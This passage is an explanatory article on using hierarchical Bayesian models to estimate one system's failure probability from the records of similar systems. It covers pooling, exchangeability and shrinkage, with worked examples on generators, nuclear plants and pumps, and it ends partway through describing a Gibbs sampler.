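# Estimating one system's failure probability from failures in similar systems with hierarchical Bayesian models

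## How the failure of one system can be evidence about another

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the same quantity for several similar units at once, using the data on each unit to help estimate the quantity for the others. Reliability engineers use such models to estimate the probability that a system will fail, even if that system has rarely or never failed. The method suits emergency generators and circuit breakers, and in principle software and AI models, provided there are records of how similar systems have performed.

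In a typical case, an operator has had a standby generator for ten years without a failure when a generator of the same family breaks down at another site. The operator's generator has the same parts and does the same work as it did the week before. Is it now more likely to fail?

The other generator's breakdown does not change the true failure probability of the operator's generator (the chance that it fails on one demand or, in this case, in one year), which depends on how the manufacturer built it and how the operator uses it. But the operator has only an estimate of that probability. If the two generators share a design, a defect that stopped the other one may also be present in the operator's, and may have been there through all ten years without a failure. So the operator has good reason to revise the estimate.

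The target system is the generator whose failure probability we want to estimate, and a peer is a similar generator whose record serves as evidence. The target's record consists of its failures and its exposure, which is the number of demands, runs or hours in which it could have failed.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Changing a belief about a fixed quantity requires the Bayesian notion of probability, which *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a review for practising reliability engineers, contrasts with the classical one. In classical statistics, a probability is a long-run frequency. A fixed but unknown quantity either lies in a given range or does not, so the probability that it lies there is 1 or 0. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, so an engineer can believe with 95% probability that the quantity lies in a given range, which is then called a 95% credible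 interval.

The calculation starts from a prior distribution, which describes how probable the engineer considers each possible value before seeing the data. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one, giving the posterior distribution. Botts gives the example of a coin from a magic shop whose owner says it favours heads. The buyer starts with a prior that favours heads, and the results of the tosses then strengthen or weaken that belief.

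Engineers often choose a beta distribution as the prior for a chance of failure per demand. A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers set its shape. These numbers act like counts of earlier failures and earlier successes. Each new failure adds one to the first number, each new success adds one to the second, and the result is again a beta distribution. Its mean is the first number divided by the sum of both. For the same mean, larger numbers express more confidence. In Botts's example, a prior with the numbers 2 and 3 and a prior with 20 and 30 both have a mean of 0.4, but the variance is 0.04 for the first and below 0.005 for the second. If a system runs continuously, engineers estimate a failure rate per hour or per year, which can be any positive number. The gamma distribution then serves as the prior, with one number that acts like a count of earlier failures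 and another that acts like a length of earlier operating time.

A clean record is hard to interpret without a prior. No failures in ten years gives a failure fraction of zero, which is implausible, and Botts remarks that it is difficult to estimate failure probability accurately with classical methods when tests produce no failures. Suppose the generator's operator starts from a flat beta prior (both numbers equal to 1, every failure chance equally credible) and counts each year as one trial. After ten clean years, the posterior mean is 1/12, or 8.3%, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.2% to 28%, so the record is compatible with both an excellent machine and a rather poor one.

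Longer records provide stronger evidence about how often failures occur. Kaplan and Garrick (1979), in *On the Use of a Bayesian Reasoning in Safety and Reliability Decisions*, applied Bayes' theorem to the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail. They found that the history of shipments up to then made it highly unlikely that a release of radioactivity happened as often as once in a thousand shipments. The owner of a single generator cannot collect a record of that size in a lifetime, and so needs data from other people's generators.

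### A family that is either sound or flawed

The simplest useful model of a peer's failure has two possibilities. A family of systems shares either a sound design, which gives each member a 1% chance of failing per year, or a flawed one, which gives each a 20% chance. Given the design, the systems fail independently, so no failure causes another. Before seeing any data, the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the design is sound.

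The target's chance of failing in the coming year is then the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

Now the operator watches one peer for a year, and it fails. A failure is twenty times as probable in a flawed family as in a sound one, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a flaw by twenty, from 1:9 to 20:9. The probability that the family is flawed rises from 10% to 69%, and the target's yearly failure probability becomes 0.31 × 1% + 0.69 × 20% = 14.1%. This is nearly five times the earlier estimate, although no one has inspected the target.

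If the peer had survived the year, the estimate would have fallen only from 2.9% to 2.6%. A failure changes the estimate more than survival does because it was much less probable beforehand (2.9% against 97.1%). The two possible new estimates, weighted by those probabilities, average exactly 2.9%, so the larger response to failure does not bias the estimate upwards.

The operator in the opening case had run its system for ten years without a failure. The probability of such a record is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for a sound system and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for a flawed one. The record therefore raises the odds against a flaw from 9 to 1 to about 76 to 1 and lowers the estimated annual failure probability to about 1.2%. The peer's failure then cuts the odds by the same factor of twenty as before, to 3.8 to 1, and raises the estimate to 5.0%. This is about a fourfold increase, compared with fivefold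 without the clean record, but the estimate starts lower and ends at a level many operators could accept.

| What the operator has seen | Probability that the family is flawed | Target's failure chance in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2.9% |
| One peer fails in one year | 69% | 14.1% |
| Ten clean years on the target | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Ten clean years on the target, then one peer failure | 21% | 5.0% |

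The peer's failure is evidence about the target only because the operator is unsure of the shared failure rate. Someone who already knew the family was flawed would put the target's failure probability at 20% both before and after the news. The estimate also depends on how many peers the operator observed. If the failed generator was one of twenty followed for a year, the one failure and the nineteen generators that ran without failing together lower the estimate from 2.9% to 1.7%. An operator who ignores the generators that kept running will overestimate the target's failure probability.

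Because all members of this family are assumed to share one failure rate, a year without failure on a peer counts exactly as much as one on the target. About fourteen such years, on peers or the target, offset one failure. Real systems of one type differ in age, upkeep and load, so an operator would normally want the target's own years to count for more.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

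Statisticians describe the choice as how far to pool the records. With no pooling, each system's estimate uses only its own record. Complete pooling combines all the records and gives every system the same estimate, as in the sound-or-flawed family.

Complete pooling works badly when data are scarce. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (Das, Guttromson and Catanach, 2024) describes this problem for electricity grid components exposed to the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Laboratory tests are so expensive that one or two items often have to represent a whole class of components. If the only item tested fails at some voltage, taking the result at face value means giving every similar component a 100% chance of failure under the same conditions. If it withstands the highest voltage the equipment can deliver, they all get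 a 0% chance. Das, Guttromson and Catanach reject both conclusions because a single test cannot establish the failure probability of a population, manufacture varies between vendors and models, and a laboratory set-up does not match every installation in the field. Their model groups components by class, brand and model, so that a test on one item influences the estimates for related items but does not fully determine them.

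A hierarchical model is the usual way to do partial pooling. The model gives each system its own failure probability and treats these probabilities as draws from a population distribution. The centre and spread of that distribution are uncertain, and the records of all the systems help to estimate them. The population distribution acts as the prior for each system's failure probability, and the system's own record updates that prior.

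Some figures from nuclear power show the effect. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, use 23 records of how often nuclear plants lost their outside power supply. Taken together the records contain 29 losses in about 332 years, or 0.09 a year. Kelly and Atwood fitted a gamma distribution to the differences between the records, and its two numbers came out at 2.1 and 23 years. For each plant this amounts to starting with 2.1 losses in 23 years already on the books and adding the plant's own losses and years to them. Three of the records then give these estimates of losses per year:

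| Own record | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loss in 3.9 years | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 losses in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0 losses in 26.3 years | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The first two plants have almost the same raw rate, but partial pooling moves the first much further towards the group average, because a single loss in under four years may well be bad luck, while five losses in 21 years are harder to attribute to chance. The third plant's clean record lowers its estimated rate, but not to zero. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is strong when a system's own record is short or when the systems differ little from one another. Partial pooling becomes complete pooling if the systems don't differ, and comes close to no pooling if they differ greatly. Kelly and Atwood found little variation between the sources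 in these data, which is why the pull is so strong.

### Where the method came from

The idea entered statistics with a theorem about estimating several unknown averages from one noisy measurement each. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more averages, a method that pulls all the measurements towards some chosen point has a smaller expected total squared error than taking each measurement at face value, whatever the true averages are. Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, reached similar estimates from a Bayesian starting point. They assumed exchangeability, the judgement that relabelling the units would not change one's beliefs about them, and obtained for each unit a weighted average of its own measurement and the overall mean. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis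 Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the first 45 turns at bat of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the remainder. Stein's method cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. Nuclear engineers came to the problem through practical work. Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980), in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, derived generic failure-rate distributions from the literature and updated them with one plant's own data. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, used Bayes' theorem both to develop the generic distribution and to specialise it to a particular machine. Kelly and Atwood call this procedure "a first cousin to modern hierarchical Bayesian analysis", and report that risk assessments for a number of US utilities relied on it. By 2005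 such two-stage models were standard practice, according to Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2005), who cite the German and Swedish reliability databases for nuclear plants as examples.

Stein's theorem concerns the total error over all the units, so it offers less to the owner of a single system than it seems to. Stein himself pointed out that someone who cares about only one of the averages gains nothing from the others, and that the overall improvement must come with worse estimates for some units. Roberto Clemente is a mild example in the baseball data. He had batted .400 in his first 45 attempts, and shrinkage reduced his estimate to .290. He went on to bat .346, so the raw figure was slightly closer. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players, but Efron and Morris note that Clemente's form in earlier years had already shown him to be an exceptional hitter. Anyone who knew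 baseball therefore had reason not to treat him as interchangeable with the other 17.

An owner who wants to learn from peers therefore also has to assume that nothing known beforehand suggests the target is better or worse than the rest of the group. If that is true, shrinking the estimates towards the group average reduces the expected error for the target as much as for any other member. Lindley and Smith insisted that this assumption be realistic before anyone uses the estimates. Their example was a field trial with both control and experimental crop varieties, where the statistician should treat the two kinds as separate groups and shrink the estimates in each towards that group's average.

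## Deciding which systems belong in the same group

Lindley and Smith wanted analysts to have a realistic reason for treating units as interchangeable before pulling their estimates towards a shared average. With machines, analysts start by checking the logbooks to see what each site counts as a failure, because two sites can report the same number of failures but define failure differently.

### What counts as a failure, and as exposure

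A standby generator can fail to start, or it can start and then stop under load. Idaho National Laboratory, a US centre for nuclear research, defines "failure on demand" in its glossary as the failure of a standby system to work when called on, although it seemed ready just before. Stopping after an hour of running is a different event, measured against hours run instead of number of starts. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, separates such events in the estimates it produced for its plant risk models. These estimates used data from 1998 to 2002 and cover about 150 combinations of component type and failure mode, across some 50 component types.

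Sites may also define failure differently. Suppose one site logs a failure whenever the generator takes more than ten seconds to reach full speed, and another only when the engine does not start at all. If an analyst puts both records into one model, the first site's machine will look worse than it is. The model will also overestimate the between-system spread, which is how much the true failure probabilities differ. The only dependable remedy is to go back to the logs and apply one definition to all of them.

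Exposure needs the same care. The Idaho glossary requires a stated unit for it, such as reactor-critical-years, site-calendar-hours or system-operating-hours. Suppose two generators each failed to start twice in ten years, but one was tested monthly and made 120 starts, while the other was tested weekly and made 520. Both failed 0.2 times per year, but the first failed on 1.7% of starts and the second on 0.4%. The fairer comparison depends on why generators fail. If starting strains the engine, starts are the better unit. If the battery slowly loses its charge while the generator stands idle, calendar time is closer to the cause, and weekly tests mostly find the flat battery sooner.

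Conditions of use must be similar enough that starts at different sites test the same ability. They need not be identical, since a model can adjust for differences that the sites have recorded. A planned test with a pre-warmed engine may provide little evidence about whether the engine will start cold in an emergency, so an owner who cares about emergencies should not count the two as the same kind of trial.

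### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Once the counts are comparable, the owner has to decide whether to hold the same beliefs about all the systems. The systems are exchangeable, in the owner's judgement, if relabelling them would not change those beliefs. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist and actuary, worked out the consequences of this judgement in a 1937 essay, *La prévision: ses lois logiques, ses sources subjectives*.

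For example, the successive starts of one generator are exchangeable for its owner if the owner considers any two records of equal length with the same number of failures equally probable, whatever the order. If one of three starts fails, it is then as likely to be the first as the last. An owner who expects the engine to wear out would not treat the starts as exchangeable, because late failures would be more probable than early ones.

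De Finetti's theorem applies if the owner would make the same judgement about any number of further starts, without limit. The probability of a particular record with k failures in n starts then has the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p)

Here p is a failure probability between 0 and 1, and F is a probability distribution over its possible values. The owner's beliefs are the same as if each of the generator's starts were an independent trial with the same fixed failure probability, and the owner were unsure of its value. F is the prior in Bayes' rule, and p is also the fraction of starts that would fail in the long run. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* states more generally that, for infinite sequences, the only exchangeable distributions are mixtures of independent, identically distributed draws.

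Exchangeable trials are usually not independent. Suppose a single machine is either sound or flawed, with the same probabilities as the family in the opening example, but with failures counted per start instead of per year. A failure followed by a success then has a probability of 2.5%, as does a success followed by a failure. But a failure at the first start makes a failure at the second much more probable, just as a peer's failure did in the family. The starts are independent only for someone who already knows whether the machine is sound or flawed.

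A hierarchical model uses the theorem a second time, one level up. The first use gives each system in a family its own unknown failure probability, and the owner judges these probabilities to be exchangeable. If the family could be extended without limit, the theorem implies that the probabilities behave like independent draws from an unknown population distribution. The theorem does not specify the shape of that distribution, so analysts who choose a beta or gamma distribution with two uncertain hyperparameters are adding an assumption that exchangeability does not justify.

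Medical statisticians use the same structure in basket trials, which test one drug on several kinds of cancer. Each cancer is a "basket" with its own unknown response rate, which corresponds to a system's failure probability. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, point out that the shared uncertain hyperparameters make the response rates positively correlated before any patient is treated. This correlation allows the results in one basket to change the estimate for another.

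Systems can be exchangeable without being alike. The cards in a shuffled deck are exchangeable while they lie face down, although no two are the same. Similarly, an owner may have no grounds for ranking a set of generators but still expect the worst to fail ten times as often as the best. Exchangeable systems can also have different estimates once their failure records are included, as was the case for Kelly and Atwood's plants.

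Treating the systems as identical requires a much stronger assumption, which needs its own argument. Zhou and Ji describe a trial of the drug larotrectinib in which analysts pooled 55 patients with 12 different cancers to estimate a single response rate of 75%. The argument for pooling was that the tumours shared a gene fusion that drives the cancer whatever tissue it arises in. Zhou and Ji treat this as a special case, since a targeted drug will often work in some cancers and not in others.

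### When the family is small

De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever, but a real group may contain only two systems. Suppose a supplier admits that it fitted a faulty part to one of two generators but cannot say which. The owner of one generator gives each a 50% chance of having the faulty part. Swapping the labels changes nothing, so the two are exchangeable. If an inspector then finds the faulty part in the other generator, the probability that the owner's generator has it falls from 50% to zero.

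A hierarchical model cannot represent this situation, in which exactly one of the two machines has the fault. If the machines were independent draws with an unknown fault probability p, the chance that both have the fault would be the average of p², and the chance that neither has it would be the average of (1 − p)². Both chances are zero here, so p would have to be 0 and 1 at once. If an exchangeable sequence can be extended indefinitely, the correlation between two of its members can't be negative. Among only n exchangeable members, it can be as low as −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for a pair and about −0.05 for a family of twenty.

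How much this matters depends on what share of the family the owner is looking at. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, considered k members taken from an exchangeable set of n, each with c possible outcomes. They showed that the joint distribution of the k members is within a distance of 2ck/n of some mixture of independent draws. With two outcomes, failure and success, the mixture's probability for any event is off by at most 4k/n. That is four percentage points for ten generators out of a fleet of 1,000. For ten out of 40 the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Diaconis and Freedman also give examples showing that the rate k/n cannot be improved.

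The bound describes the worst case, and uncertainty about the number of faulty machines usually has a larger effect than the family's finite size. Suppose that either none or four of twenty machines have a fault, with equal probability, so the target has a 10% chance of having one. If a peer turns out to be faulty, three of the other nineteen machines must also be faulty, and the target's chance rises to 15.8%. Treating the machines as independent draws from an infinite family, with a fault rate of either zero or 20%, would overstate the increase somewhat and put the chance at 20%.

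The owner needs to ask whether the family could have been larger. If the twenty machines came from a production line that could have made a twenty-first in the same way, they are a sample of its output, and independent draws from a population distribution are a fair description. That description doesn't fit if the machines shared a fixed stock of good and bad parts. Zhou and Ji make the same distinction, noting that independent draws from a common distribution are a stronger assumption than finite exchangeability.

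### Partial exchangeability

Often the owner knows something that rules out full exchangeability but still expects the systems to have a lot in common. For this case de Finetti proposed partial exchangeability, which means that relabelling systems of the same kind doesn't change the probability of the results, but relabelling across kinds may. If there are two makes of generator, A and B, the probability of a set of results depends on how many of each make failed, not just on the total. In *Partial Exchangeability and Sufficiency* (1984), Diaconis and Freedman treated the general case in this way, by asking which summary of the data is enough to determine the data's probability.

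If the number of machines of each make could be extended without limit, the owner's beliefs can be represented by an unknown failure probability for each make and a joint prior over the two. The joint prior determines how much one make's record changes the owner's estimate for the other. If the owner is certain that the two probabilities are equal, the machines are fully exchangeable again. Failures in make B don't change the estimate for make A if the prior treats the probabilities as independent. Most owners' beliefs will fall between these extremes.

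Analysts build partial exchangeability into a model by forming subgroups or by regressing on the known differences. Zhou and Ji describe subgroups for basket trials. If earlier trials suggest that the cancers fall into sets with similar success rates, each set can have its own prior. As an example with generators, six air-cooled machines might have 6 failures in 300 starts and four water-cooled ones 1 failure in 200. The estimate for a new water-cooled machine with no record would start from about 1.4% if all ten formed one group, and from about 0.5% if the water-cooled machines formed their own group. But the lower figure is based on a single failure, so it is much less certain. A further level in the model can link the averages of the two subgroups, much as Das, Guttromson and Catanach did for grid components.

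Regression suits differences of degree, such as age or load. Dunn, Kavvada and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Methods for Modeling Electrical Grid Component Failures*, make the failure probability of a component depend on the stress it meets. For a single kind of stress, such as wind speed x, their formula is

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(x − α)])

The threshold α is the wind speed at which failure is as likely as survival, and the slope β sets how quickly the failure probability rises around it. With a threshold of 40 metres per second and a slope of 0.5, a pole has a failure probability of 0.7% in a wind of 30 metres per second and about 0.005% in a wind of 20. Two poles with the same threshold and slope can therefore have very different failure records because one stands on a ridge. Once the model accounts for wind, the owner only has to judge the remaining differences exchangeable,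 which Zhou and Ji call conditional exchangeability. Dunn and colleagues illustrate the form of this adjustment with ten years of hourly wind data from a site in Northern California, but they simulated the failures, so their work is not evidence about how real poles break.

Systems with dissimilar raw rates can sometimes be grouped by comparing a different quantity. Cancers differ in how well they respond to standard treatment, so they may be unlikely to have similar response rates to a new drug. Zhou and Ji describe a model that instead compares improvements over the standard rate, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't). A generator owner could similarly compare each machine with the handbook figure for its model. An old model that fails at 6% of starts against an expected 4%, and a new one that fails at 1.5%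 against an expected 1%, both have about one and a half times the expected odds of failure. The owner may well find these ratios exchangeable even if the raw rates are not.

Splitting systems into subgroups leaves each system with fewer peers to learn from, and each regression coefficient adds an unknown to estimate. Eight generators are too few to estimate separate corrections for age, climate, fuel, load and maintenance, so the owner has to pick the differences most likely to affect failure probability.

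### A procedure for forming the group

Before looking at any failure records, the owner should list the known differences between the systems: design, manufacturer, age, maintenance, load, environment and how often each site tests. Making the list first matters more than making it detailed, because someone who has already seen the records will find it hard not to give more weight to differences that happen to explain the failures.

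The next step is to ask whether the owner, given two systems described only by the items on the list, would bet at even odds that a particular one is worse. If so, the two are not exchangeable as they stand. This test is a practical version of Zhou and Ji's condition for basket trials, where exchangeability is reasonable if nothing known beforehand suggests that the drug works better in some cancers than in others.

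A single bet can miss subgroups within a set of systems. Suppose five generators come from one factory and five from another, and the owner has no idea which factory is better. The owner would have no reason to bet on either generator in any pair. Yet if one generator failed, the owner would worry more about the other four from its factory than about the five from the other factory, so the ten are only partially exchangeable. It is therefore also worth asking whether one system's failure would change the owner's expectations equally for all the others.

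The answers for a fleet of generators might look like this:

| Known difference | What the owner believes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | It has no bearing on failure | Ignore it |
| Two factories | Neither is known to be worse, but machines from one factory are probably more alike | Form linked subgroups |
| Age from 2 to 30 years | Older machines fail more often | Add age as a covariate (a variable in a regression) |
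| One site logs slow starts as failures | The counts mean different things | Recount from the logs, or exclude the site |
| One "generator" is a bank of batteries | It has no important cause of failure in common with the rest | Exclude it |

Excluding a system is the most drastic of these choices and should be rare. It is justified if the systems have no cause of failure in common, or if there is no way to make their failure counts comparable. The record of a somewhat different system still contains some information, which a subgroup or a covariate preserves.

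### Peers that have failed

After a failure, the owners of similar systems tend to look for reasons why theirs are different. They will always find some, because no two systems are identical. If any difference is enough to drop the failed system from the group, no failure can ever count against the design.

The sound-or-flawed family from the opening example shows how much excluding failed systems can distort the estimate. Suppose an owner follows twenty peers for a year and four of them fail. With all twenty in the group, the probability that the design is flawed rises from 10% to 99.8%, and the target's failure probability for the coming year rises from 2.9% to 20%. If the owner excludes the four because they "must have been unusual", only the sixteen that didn't fail remain, and the target's estimated failure probability falls to 1.1%, lower than before the owner had any data. In a hierarchical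 model, excluding the worst systems also makes the group look more alike than it is, so the model pulls every estimate more strongly towards an average that is too low.

But investigations do find real differences, and it would be foolish to ignore them because they were found late. Suppose an inquiry finds that all four failed generators had an old type of fuel filter, and that the target has the new type. The owner may use this finding if the same rule applies to every machine, whether or not it failed. If two of the sixteen survivors also have the old filter, they must be removed from the group along with the four that failed, and their failure-free years must be excluded too. The rule also applies to the target, so if it had the old filter, those six generators would be its closest peers.

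The owner also has to allow for the number of features compared in the search for a cause. If the filter had nothing to do with the failures, the chance that all four would fall among the six machines that have it is 15 in 4,845, or about 0.3%. But an inquiry that compared thirty unrelated features, each shared by six machines, would have about a 9% chance of finding at least one such match by luck. Evidence from outside the failure counts helps, such as a clogged filter in the wreckage, a bench test that reproduces the breakdown, or later failures that fit the same pattern. Without it, adding a covariate for filter type with a cautious prior is safer than excluding the six machines, because they still contribute to the estimate.

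The same caution applies to subgroups that appear only in the results. In a trial of the drug vemurafenib, patients with lung cancer and patients with two rare disorders of immune cells had similar response rates. Two groups with colorectal cancer also had response rates similar to each other. Treating these as fixed subgroups and then estimating each one's response rate would use the data twice and make the estimates too certain. Zhou and Ji describe models that give every basket the same prior chance of belonging to each of several hidden subgroups, then update those chances using the results, so the final estimates include the uncertainty about the grouping.

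### Whether exchangeability only records ignorance

Critics can object that exchangeability lets people use more evidence when they know less about their systems. An owner who has never looked into how two generators differ will judge them exchangeable and can use one generator's failure record as evidence about the other, while an owner who knows the differences has to give up some of that evidence. The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Wright, for instance, interpret the similarity of two systems as indifference between them, and an owner may be indifferent only because they haven't compared the two.

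Exchangeability alone does not make one system's failures informative about another's. Suppose an owner gives a generator and a lift the same prior distribution and treats their failure probabilities as independent. The two are exchangeable, since swapping them changes nothing, but a breakdown of the lift does not change the estimate for the generator. One system's record informs the estimate for another only if the owner is also unsure about something they share, such as the quality of a common design. The owner needs engineering reasons to assume that the systems share such a feature. How strongly the evidence carries over then depends on the prior for the spread between systems, which exchangeability does not supply.

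Other people can also challenge the judgement. An owner who treats twelve generators as exchangeable is claiming that no listed difference between them gives reason to think one is more likely to fail than another. If a maintenance engineer points out that three of them stand in salt air, the owner has to add a covariate or explain why salt doesn't matter. The alternatives are open to challenge too, and they assume more. Complete pooling assumes that all twelve failure probabilities are equal, and no pooling assumes that a defect in eleven machines of one design is no evidence about the twelfth.

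The objection still has some force against an owner who never listed the differences between the systems. One owner can choose a model after a month with the maintenance records, another can choose the same model after a glance at the brand name, and their results will look equally precise. A reviewer can tell the two apart only if the owners recorded which differences they considered and why each one seemed not to matter.

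## Building the model for failure counts

After the owner has selected a group, engineers usually choose a population distribution that keeps the arithmetic simple. They combine a gamma distribution with Poisson counts for failures over running time, and a beta distribution with binomial counts for failures on demand.

| Level | Failures over time | Failures on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's record | xᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢtᵢ) | xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ) |
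| Each system's true rate or probability | λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β) | pᵢ ~ Beta(a, b) |
| The group | α, β ~ hyperprior | a, b ~ hyperprior |

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". System i has failed xᵢ times, either in tᵢ hours at a true rate λᵢ or in nᵢ demands with a true failure probability pᵢ. The hyperprior is the prior distribution for the hyperparameters, which describe the group as a whole. Both models assume that a system's rate or probability stays constant while its failures are being counted, so neither suits a system that is wearing out.

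### The shrinkage formula

Suppose for the moment that α and β are known, and take one system with x failures in t hours. Leaving out constants, the two parts of Bayes' rule are

likelihood: λˣ exp(−λt)

prior: λᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βλ)

Multiplying them gives λᵅ⁺ˣ⁻¹ exp[−(β + t)λ]. This is another gamma distribution, with α + x in place of α and β + t in place of β. The mean of a gamma distribution is its first number divided by its second, so the estimated rate is

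(α + x)/(β + t) = w × (x/t) + (1 − w) × (α/β), where w = t/(β + t)

Here x/t is the system's raw rate and α/β is the mean of the population distribution. The estimate is a weighted average of the two, and the weight w on the raw rate depends only on how t compares with β. The weights are equal when t equals β. For the 23 records of lost outside power in the opening section, β was 23 years, so a plant needs 23 years of records before its raw rate gets as much weight as the population mean.

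The other hyperparameter, α, sets how much the systems differ. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution is its mean divided by √α, so a small α means a wide spread. If the group's mean rate stays the same, a smaller α also requires a smaller β, so the formula shrinks every estimate less.

The beta-binomial model works the same way. A system with x failures in n demands has an estimated failure probability of (a + x)/(a + b + n), and the weight on its own record is n/(a + b + n). Suppose a family of generators has a = 1 and b = 49, so the average failure probability is 2% and the prior is worth 50 starts. A generator with 3 failures in 50 starts has a raw failure fraction of 6% and an estimate of 4%, halfway to the average. After 30 failures in 500 starts, the raw fraction is still 6%, but the estimate is 5.6%.

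### Ten pumps

A standard example in the statistical literature is a set of ten power plant pumps that failed 75 times in about 350,000 hours of combined running time. It goes back to Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh's *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (1986), and George, Makov and Smith later did a full hierarchical analysis of the pumps. *Pumps*, a worked example for the MultiBUGS statistical software, gives the data and the model from that analysis. The Mamba package's example, also called *Pumps*, lists the same failure counts and running times.

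Under the hyperpriors that George, Makov and Smith chose, the posterior means of α and β are about 0.70 and 0.93 thousand hours. Putting these two values into the formula gives the following estimates for six of the pumps, in failures per thousand hours:

| Own record | Raw rate | Weight on own record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 94,300 hours | 0.053 | 99% | 0.060 |
| 1 failure in 15,700 hours | 0.064 | 94% | 0.102 |
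| 19 failures in 31,400 hours | 0.605 | 97% | 0.609 |
| 1 failure in 1,050 hours | 0.952 | 53% | 0.859 |
| 4 failures in 2,100 hours | 1.905 | 69% | 1.551 |
| 22 failures in 10,500 hours | 2.095 | 92% | 1.986 |

The population mean is 0.70/0.93, or 0.75 failures per thousand hours. The pump with 94,300 hours has an exposure about a hundred times β, so its estimate moves only 1% of the way from its raw rate towards that mean. A pump with 1,050 hours has an exposure only slightly greater than β, so its estimate moves 47% of the way.

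A pump's estimate can differ from its raw rate by a large proportion even when its own record has a high weight. For the pump with one failure in 15,700 hours, that weight is 94%, but the estimate is 60% higher than the raw rate because the group mean is nearly twelve times that rate. An owner who cares about ratios, such as whether one pump is twice as reliable as another, should therefore look at the estimate as well as the weight.

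The population mean is also well above the pooled rate of 0.21 failures per thousand hours (75 failures in 350,000 hours). Pooling counts every hour equally, so the few pumps with long records largely determine the pooled rate. The population mean describes a typical pump drawn from the group, so it is the better starting point for an eleventh pump with no record.

The gap between those two figures is a concern because the model assumes that a pump's running time provides no information about its rate. Here it seems to, since the five pumps with the shortest running times all have raw rates of at least 0.57, while four of the other five are below 0.12. If the pumps with short running times mostly stand idle and fail when they start, running time is a poor measure of their exposure, and the analyst should not treat all ten pumps as a single exchangeable group.

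### How the peers' records reach the target

Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, state the two independence assumptions behind the model. Given the hyperparameters, one plant's failure rate is independent of the other plants' rates and records. Given its own rate, a plant's failure count is independent of everything else. So if the hyperparameters were known exactly, the other plants' records would not affect the target plant's failure rate estimate.

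The peers' records therefore affect the estimate only through what the analyst believes about α and β. Analysts commonly use three methods to handle these two numbers.

**Empirical Bayes** estimates α and β from the data and then treats them as known. Averaging the Poisson distribution over all possible values of λ gives each failure count a negative binomial distribution that depends only on α, β and the exposure. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the observed counts for all the systems and finds the α and β that make the product largest. For the ten pumps, α is about 0.82 and β is about 1.26 thousand hours. With these values, the estimate for a pump with one failure in 1,050 hours is 0.79 failures per thousand hours, compared with 0.86 in the table.

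Empirical Bayes is fast, but it omits the uncertainty about α and β, so its intervals tend to be too narrow. This makes little difference if there are many systems and they clearly agree. For the 23 records of lost outside power, Kelly and Atwood obtained the same mean and 90% interval (0.02 to 0.20 losses a year) from empirical Bayes and from a full hierarchical analysis. They warn that the two do not usually match so well. Idaho National Laboratory's RADS software for reliability data applies a correction to its beta-binomial estimates that makes each plant's interval somewhat wider without changing its mean.

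In 1987, Vaurio proposed a simpler form of empirical Bayes that fits a gamma distribution by matching its mean and variance to estimates from the plants' data. Bunea and colleagues report that it cannot be used with only two plants, or if no plant has had a failure. They also found its estimates too optimistic for a plant with a low failure rate whose peers have high ones.

**The two-stage method** keeps the uncertainty about the hyperparameters. In the first stage, the peers' records update the hyperprior, which yields a distribution for the failure rate of another plant. In the second stage, the target's own record updates that distribution. Kaplan's version used a lognormal population distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed, and replaced the difficult integrals with sums over a grid of possible values. The Swedish T-Book and German ZEDB databases use methods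 of this kind. In Sweden, Pörn developed a version with a gamma distribution.

The calculation's weakness is that its result can depend on where the analyst cuts off the grid. For one data set, Bunea and colleagues found that the likelihood of α and β had a ridge rather than a clear peak. If systems look much alike, a large α with a large β fits almost as well as an even larger pair with the same ratio, so the data do not determine where the grid should end. They cite earlier work in which different limits changed the median and the upper end of the interval by up to a factor of five. With a lognormal distribution, the likelihood did have a peak, and any range that contained it gave nearly the same result.

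**Full hierarchical Bayes by simulation** treats all the unknown quantities at once. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw a long series of values from the posterior distribution. For the pumps, George, Makov and Smith used a version called the Gibbs sampler, which repeats three steps:

1. Using the current α and β, draw a rate for each pump from a gamma distribution with α + xᵢ and β + tᵢ.
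2. Using those rates and the current α, draw a new β, which also follows a gamma distribution.
3. Using the rates and the new β, draw a new α by a numerical method, because its distribution has no standard form.

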